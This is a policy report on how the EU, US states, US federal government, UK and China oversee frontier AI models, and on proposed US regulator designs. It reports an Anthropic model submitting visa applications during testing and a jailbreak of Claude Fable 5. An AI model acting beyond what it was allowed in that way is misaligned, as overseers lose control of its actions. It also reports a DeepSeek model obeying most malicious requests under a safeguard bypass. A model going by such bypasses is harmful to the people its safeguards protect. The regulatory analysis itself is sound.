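In the European Union, the United States and Britain, a developer can release a frontier model without first getting a regulator's approval. Public bodies in all three do oversee these models, but some can fine a developer hundreds of millions of euros and others can only ask for its cooperation. In early December 2026 the main arrangements were as follows:

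| | Information-gathering | Standard-setting | Behaviour-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Developers report to the AI Office, which can also test models | General duties in the AI Act, with detail in a voluntary code | The Commission can fine developers and restrict or withdraw models |
| **California** | Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services | Developers write and publish their own safety frameworks | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
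| **New York** (from January 2027) | Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers write and publish their own safety frameworks | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **US federal government** | CAISI tests models by agreement | Voluntary pledges | Export controls, requests and public pressure |
| **United Kingdom** | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | General principles for existing regulators | Sector regulators act on particular uses |
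| **China** | Developers test their services and file the results | A national standard, mainly on content | The internet regulator can keep a service off the market |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and does so through its AI Office. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

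The EU's AI Act requires most developers to document how they built a model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must then test the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce the dangers it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

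The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

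The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework setting out which levels of risk it will accept, and gives the AI Office a report on each new model. The framework must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

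The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act but has to find its own way to show that it complies, much as a manufacturer does when it departs from the FAA's software guidance.

National authorities oversee how companies use AI, for example in recruitment or medical equipment. An authority that needs information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to get it. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus, in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states agreed on it in May 2026. Under the package, the AI Office takes over responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI products when the same company developed both the product and its model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The package also postpones the main rules on high-risk uses to December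 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It leaves the main duties of model developers in place.

The AI Office is not an independent agency. It belongs to the Commission department in charge of digital policy, and is also tasked with encouraging European companies to develop and adopt AI. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it had a similar combination of jobs, promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. The EU requires its data protection authorities to be completely independent, so its choice for AI is surprising. One advantage of the arrangement is that the Commission has long experience of fining large American technology companies under competition law. But the commissioners who decide on a fine also negotiate with the American government over trade.

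### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

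Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it, and the EU's duties mostly concern models on the market. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

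California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires, receives the reports but cannot fine anyone. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the EU, a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company of that size, California's penalty matters mainly because of the publicity.

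New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience of examining large companies than an emergency service. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

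The federal government could challenge both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

### CAISI

The federal government does most of its civilian testing of frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

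CAISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to major models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026. CAISI needs no agreement to test foreign models that anyone can download. In September 2025, it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

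CAISI can tell a developer that its model is dangerous but cannot delay the release. An executive order of June 2026 kept this approach. It created a voluntary review in which developers could give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

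### The export controls on Fable 5

Within days, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market by another route. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more capable system for cybersecurity work. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. Officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to break into computer systems.

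On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter that prohibited it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed exposed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying this standard to every developer would practically stop new releases. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the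 problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the danger, but the letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders could not judge whether the government's reaction was proportionate.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive technology, including through "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under its regulations, the department can notify a single company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several problems with using this power against Anthropic.

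The letter restricted people from every foreign country, although the regulation it relied on concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter also treated access to a model as an export. The regulations count the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees only its answers, not its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

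The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers (distillation). Anthropic has often warned about this itself. The *Harvard Law Review* essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A legal technology company sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

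The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed trusted companies and government agencies on a list, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). These terms resemble licence conditions, but officials and the company negotiated them privately, with no published rule or public comment.

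There were few checks on the decision. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it has a harder case to make than the insurer that challenged the airbag decision.

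Export controls are also poorly suited to this kind of danger. They restrict users by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The letter stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that checked passports could have obeyed the letter and left the jailbreak available to millions of people.

The episode may still have made developers more willing to accept informal requests. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block dangerous models, but it wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

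### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

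President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on social media five days later. He said it would coordinate federal work on AI but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

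Congress did not create the SI Force, and its legal basis is thin. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order published on the day of the accord, did not create it either. That order came before the force and told federal officials to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. A president can form a committee of officials and tell them how to use the powers that Congress has already given their departments, but neither an announcement nor a charter can impose new duties on a private company.

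The force has nonetheless told companies what to do. It first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force instructed AI companies to report and immediately correct any such behaviour. Its leaders warned that delays "will not be tolerated", but its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the force, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

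On 3 December, the six companies agreed to deadlines for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each is to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor for the same purpose
- announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls, which should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

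All of this is voluntary, although Trump has called the accord "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies have no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that led to many false reports in Gujarat. A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments might be sued for deceiving customers or investors. One that simply missed the deadline would probably face only criticism, unless officials used some other power to put pressure on it, which a developer could not rule out after the events of June.

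### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government department for science and technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It employs some of the most experienced public-sector testers of frontier models, and developers often let it examine a model before release. According to Anthropic, it was among the groups that together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

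The institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model, make a developer correct a fault or stop a release. This may make developers more willing to cooperate, because they risk less by showing a problem to a body that cannot punish them. But they can also withdraw their cooperation, and they have most reason to do so when they expect bad results.

Existing regulators cover uses of AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator oversees diagnostic software, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees banks that use AI to make lending decisions. In 2023 the government gave regulators five general principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to challenge decisions, but did not place them under a statutory duty to apply them. None of these regulators is responsible for the safety of a general-purpose model as a whole. If the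 same model causes problems in hospitals, banks and schools, three regulators may each see part of the problem, and none can order the developer to fix the model for every use.

The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but in November 2026 its government was still putting international agreement first. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. When Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, it will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham indicated that such principles should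 come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

Most frontier developers are American, so an international agreement might achieve more than a British law. But a British law could give the institute a right of access to models sold in Britain without requiring other countries to agree.

### China

Since August 2023, a Chinese company has had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The company tests its own service and submits the results to the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The local office checks the results and passes the application to the national office. By March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

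The technical requirements issued in 2024 are unusually precise. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of prohibited questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Officials can order a company to correct or suspend its service.

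This is close to premarket approval, but the tests deal mainly with what a model tells users, including whether it contradicts official political values. A model that can help an expert attack a power grid could still pass them. The rules also don't apply to models that a company develops and uses but doesn't offer to the public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the closest outside scrutiny now comes from private evaluators working inside the developers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

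In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator who can talk to engineers and read internal documents may learn things that a test of the finished product would miss, such as that a team found a danger and released the model anyway. The right to publish also gives METR more independence than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had.

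AI evaluators have less power than bank examiners. A bank cannot refuse its examiners, and a regulator that receives a bad report can order the bank to change. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite their evaluators. If METR found that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the company and perhaps the public, but it could not stop the release. Its report would be more useful to a government that had the power to act on it.

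### The weakest component in each jurisdiction

In the EU the weakest component is behaviour-modification, even though the Commission has the strongest legal powers in the West. It has been able to use them against model developers only since August 2026. Withdrawing a popular American model would deprive European businesses of a product they use every day and risk a trade dispute with Washington. The police who enforced the Dangerous Dogs Act also had ample powers, and soon stopped using them. A single large fine would do much to show that the Commission's AI Office is willing to keep using its own.

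California and New York are weakest in standard-setting. Their laws make developers publish safety frameworks and follow them, but do not set an acceptable level of risk. A developer therefore has less to fear from the attorney general if its promises are vague. Legislators chose this approach partly because experts disagree about what a good standard would be, and partly because the industry had fought stricter proposals. Small fines are another weakness, but raising them would not help much if careful companies responded by promising less.

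The federal government also lacks a standard for when to intervene. CAISI can find dangerous abilities, and the Commerce Department took two models off the market in an evening. But no published rule set how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify this, so other developers could not tell how to avoid the same action. The administration has preferred voluntary agreements to rules, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would create a regulator.

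Britain is weakest in behaviour-modification, because ministers have not asked Parliament to give the AI Security Institute any powers. The institute may know more about a model's dangers than any other public body in Europe, but it can only pass on what it finds. Britain's policy on radon in homes had the same weakness.

China is weakest in standard-setting, at least for catastrophic risks. Its regulator examines services before the public can use them and can refuse to register them, which no Western AI regulator can do. But the authorities designed this filing system mainly to control information. If they added tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, they could use it to block the public release of models that failed.

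## What designs for a frontier AI regulator have been proposed?

The American government tests frontier models only when their developers agree, and it has no published standard for taking one off the market. During 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and scholars proposed more than a dozen plans to change this. Most would create a new regulator, public or private. The plans differ mainly on who should test models, who should be able to stop a release and whether states may keep their own rules.

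### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

By early December, three bills led the debate in Congress. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and private "independent verification organisations" would evaluate the model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan revised in November, also relies on private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

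The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before anyone used it, even within the company. Models would have to meet government standards. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties.

The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills unless Congress passes them within weeks. Democrats will control the next Congress, but the president can veto the bills it passes.

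The table compares two of the bills, Thomas's detailed plan for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and existing law. The FRONTIER Act entries follow the bill's July version, except on state law.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Thomas's SRO | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Private non-profit body under a government agency | Existing agencies, courts and states |
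| **Who is covered** | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Developers of frontier models | The same threshold, later a test of abilities | Anyone who causes harm, plus large developers under some state laws |
| **Who tests** | Licensed private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies | The SRO's staff | Developers, and CAISI by agreement |
| **Who can stop a release** | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Commerce Secretary | The SRO or its supervisor | Commerce Department, through export controls |
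| **Who pays for testing** | The largest developers hire a verifier | The government employs the testers | A levy on suppliers of computing power | Developers, and taxpayers for CAISI |
| **Appeal** | A hearing, then federal courts | The sponsors promise "due process" | The SRO's board, the supervisor, then a federal court | Courts, with limited review of export controls |
| **Stronger state laws** | Remain | Remain | Not addressed | Remain |

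Defining which companies to cover is difficult. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers in the July bill. Any company that had begun training a model above the threshold had to report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI in three years, also had to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, needed a private verifier to assess it continuously.

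A laboratory that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would fall into the lowest tier because it had no revenue. It would have no framework, audit or verifier, even if its model were the most dangerous in the world.

The July bill also let the regulator raise the thresholds, but a regulator might well need to lower them. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer could escape the law. Thomas would let the supervising agency update the threshold and bring individual companies under the law if they had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid the threshold.

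### Limits on the pace of development

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI draft would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or limit the resources they put into developing them, and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. A limit on computation would be easier to enforce than a limit on abilities, because inspectors can count chips, but a model may gain an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

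Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem. It also means that, for more than a year, the Secretary could probably halt models before the government had written the standards for when to do so.

Shorter deadlines carry a different risk, that the regulator will depend on companies to draft its rules. The July FRONTIER Act gave a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill created this office in a single line of its definitions. An official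 who has to hire a staff and write all three sets in six months will probably rely heavily on the companies' drafts, because few others know enough to write them.

### Federal rules and state rules

Earlier plans would have overridden many state laws. One was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representative Jay Obernolte published in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state AI laws. The July FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte led with Trahan, was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, report incidents or submit to outside audits. States could still have protected children and regulated how companies use AI.

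A Senate draft in September proposed a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

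Some still support a single national law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for the Cato Institute that a federal framework must replace state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. The cost depends on what the states require. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York will give them 72 hours, so a company that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Compliance would be much harder if five states each had to approve a model before release, since the slowest state would determine the release date for the whole country.

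An override would also make a weak federal law more harmful, because states could no longer make up for it with their own laws and Congress might not return to the subject for years.

### Choosing a host department

Thomas argues that the president can control any federal agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*, so where a supervisor sits in government matters less for its independence than it once did. Thomas therefore recommends that Congress choose an agency for its expertise and suitability.

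He finds a drawback in every candidate. The Securities and Exchange Commission has more experience of supervising private regulators than any other agency, but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon. The Department of Energy would see every question in terms of energy, and the Treasury has too little to do with the technology. A committee of several agencies would be cumbersome. A new independent agency would start without bad habits, but would need the most difficult legislation and could take years to start work.

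Thomas would put the new supervisor in the Commerce Department because CAISI is already there, although he admits that the department traditionally promotes industry. He would split CAISI, moving the staff who test models before release into the supervisor and leaving those who develop standards or assess foreign models in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate companies. This would protect the institute's neutrality, but the supervisor would still have a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because it would answer to a Commerce Secretary who also has to help American companies sell more.

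Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a separate Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. His bill would also permanently ban "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). To enforce the ban, the department would need a legal definition of superintelligence and a test for it, neither of which exists yet.

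A regulator needs enough staff to keep up with new models, wherever it is located. OpenAI published a framework in June that would build on CAISI and use private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that the framework's requirements would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. It also questioned the plan to build a private assessment industry from nothing. With only about five leading laboratories, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently.

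The institute looks affordable on a rough calculation. If five laboratories each released a major model every two months, and ten people spent six weeks evaluating each of the 30 models a year, the work would take 1,800 person-weeks, or about 40 full-time staff. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $40 million a year. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, plus fees, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Limits on civil service pay are therefore a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Keeping evaluators inside the companies all year, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, would cost more but allow them to see more.

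### A private regulator with a public supervisor

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers, and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. Google had published a similar plan in June. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to release a model in the United States.

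Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for such a body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the body would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The administration has since announced its voluntary accord with AI companies and set up the Super Intelligence Force, but neither creates a regulator of this kind.

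*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October, the government had still not published the framework behind it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put this approach into law. Developers would still need permission, but the rules would be public.

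Thomas specifies details that the other plans for a self-regulatory organisation leave open. All American frontier developers would have to join. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove its members, which would protect them from a president who disliked their decisions. Hassabis wanted winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, on the board, but Thomas would look for judgement, political skill and a willingness to challenge managers, since technical staff would write the rules.

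A new governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Thomas thinks this would select governors whom companies respect. It would also give companies a veto. If there were ten industry governors, five could block any candidate they considered too strict.

The supervising agency could reject board candidates but not choose them, which may affect whether courts treat the regulator as part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, partly because the government permanently controlled the appointment of most of its directors. If a court treated an AI regulator the same way, the regulator's board might lose its protection from the president. Even a private board would not be fully protected,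 because the supervising agency would approve its budget and could change its rules.

Thomas would fund the SRO through a levy on companies that supply computing power, and these companies would pass the cost on to their customers. If those customers spent $400 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $400 million. Foreign users of American data centres would contribute too, and no single developer could threaten to withdraw its share. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy to keep the regulator from being underfunded or growing too large.

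Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models that anyone can download, and a company using one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get round this.

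### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has pointed to aviation as an example for AI testing. The FAA's method is attractive for AI because it tailors the requirements to each design, so officials don't need one list of tests that suits every product. But the method works best when most of a new aircraft resembles an old one. The FAA struggled with the novel MCAS software, and a new AI model may have many abilities that its predecessor lacked.

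In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. He also fears that passing the bill would end the pressure for anything stronger.

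The July FRONTIER Act would also have had this effect, by replacing a broad, vague power with a narrow, clear one. Its emergency orders would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could no longer have used export controls for that purpose, as it did against Anthropic's Fable 5. In return, officials would have had a power designed for AI that covered American users as well as foreigners, and developers would have had a hearing. That exchange could be worthwhile only if the new power were strong enough to deal with an emergency.

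OpenAI's framework also includes liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for companies that follow the other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the rest of the framework depends on this liability for its consequences, but notes that OpenAI states the liability only as a principle. The framework leaves open what a victim would have to prove, and companies cannot plan for liability until legislators decide that.

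### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed giving private bodies a larger role. The government would set the results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. They would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients caused too much harm.

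The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are a limited version of this idea. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom and supports the bill, argues that officials cannot write perfect rules for such a fast-moving technology. According to Capitol Releases, he wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Accountability of this kind works poorly for rare disasters. If one verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 0.1% chance, the careless verifier still has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. The government would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work long before it could tell from results which was better.

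Competition may also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The July bill would have guarded against this in part by licensing verifiers, banning them from issuing misleading reports, giving them the right to see unredacted records at any time, and having Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence. But a very large developer would still have hired its own verifier, and the sponsors' summary does not include random assignment or payment from a central fund, two of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

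NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that outside audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. Safety groups replied that having no outside auditors would be riskier. Requiring auditors to keep company information confidential could reduce the risk to companies, and banks already show their examiners very sensitive records.

### A disputed test under three designs

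Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. In tests on a copy of an electricity company's computer network, the model takes control in 12 of 40 attempts. The developer objects that the testers gave the model passwords that no real attacker would have, and that its safeguards would block such a request from the public.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the verifier retained by a very large developer could see the result and would have to decide whether the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If it found such a risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could stop the release for 45 days on a preliminary finding. Before doing so, the Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a full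 written finding and last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, and the company could then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court there.

If the verifier accepted the point about the passwords, it would not have to refer the case. The company might still have to report the risk, because the bill required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models.

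Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would run the tests, so the government would know the results immediately. The Commerce Secretary would decide whether the model was too dangerous. A company that disputed a test's design would have to argue with an official whose own staff had designed it, which makes an outside appeal more important. A federal court could hear the appeal, but few judges could tell whether the passwords made the test unrealistic.

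In Thomas's plan, the SRO's examiners would find the problem and first try to settle it, perhaps by repeating the tests without the passwords or allowing a release with closer monitoring. If that failed, the SRO would hold a formal hearing. The company could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE AI Act draft | Thomas's SRO |
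|---|---|---|---|
| **Who learns of the result** | The company's verifier, then the Commerce Secretary if it refers the case | Government evaluators | The SRO's examiners |
| **Who decides** | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | The SRO |
| **Who hears the appeal** | An administrative hearing, then federal courts | Federal courts | The board, the supervisor, then a federal court |
| **What happens meanwhile** | The company can release the model unless the Secretary acts | The model must first meet the government's standard | The model must first pass the SRO's tests |

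The last row matters most to the company. Delay hurts the developer if a model needs approval before it goes on sale, but it hurts the public if the model goes on sale unless an official steps in to stop it.

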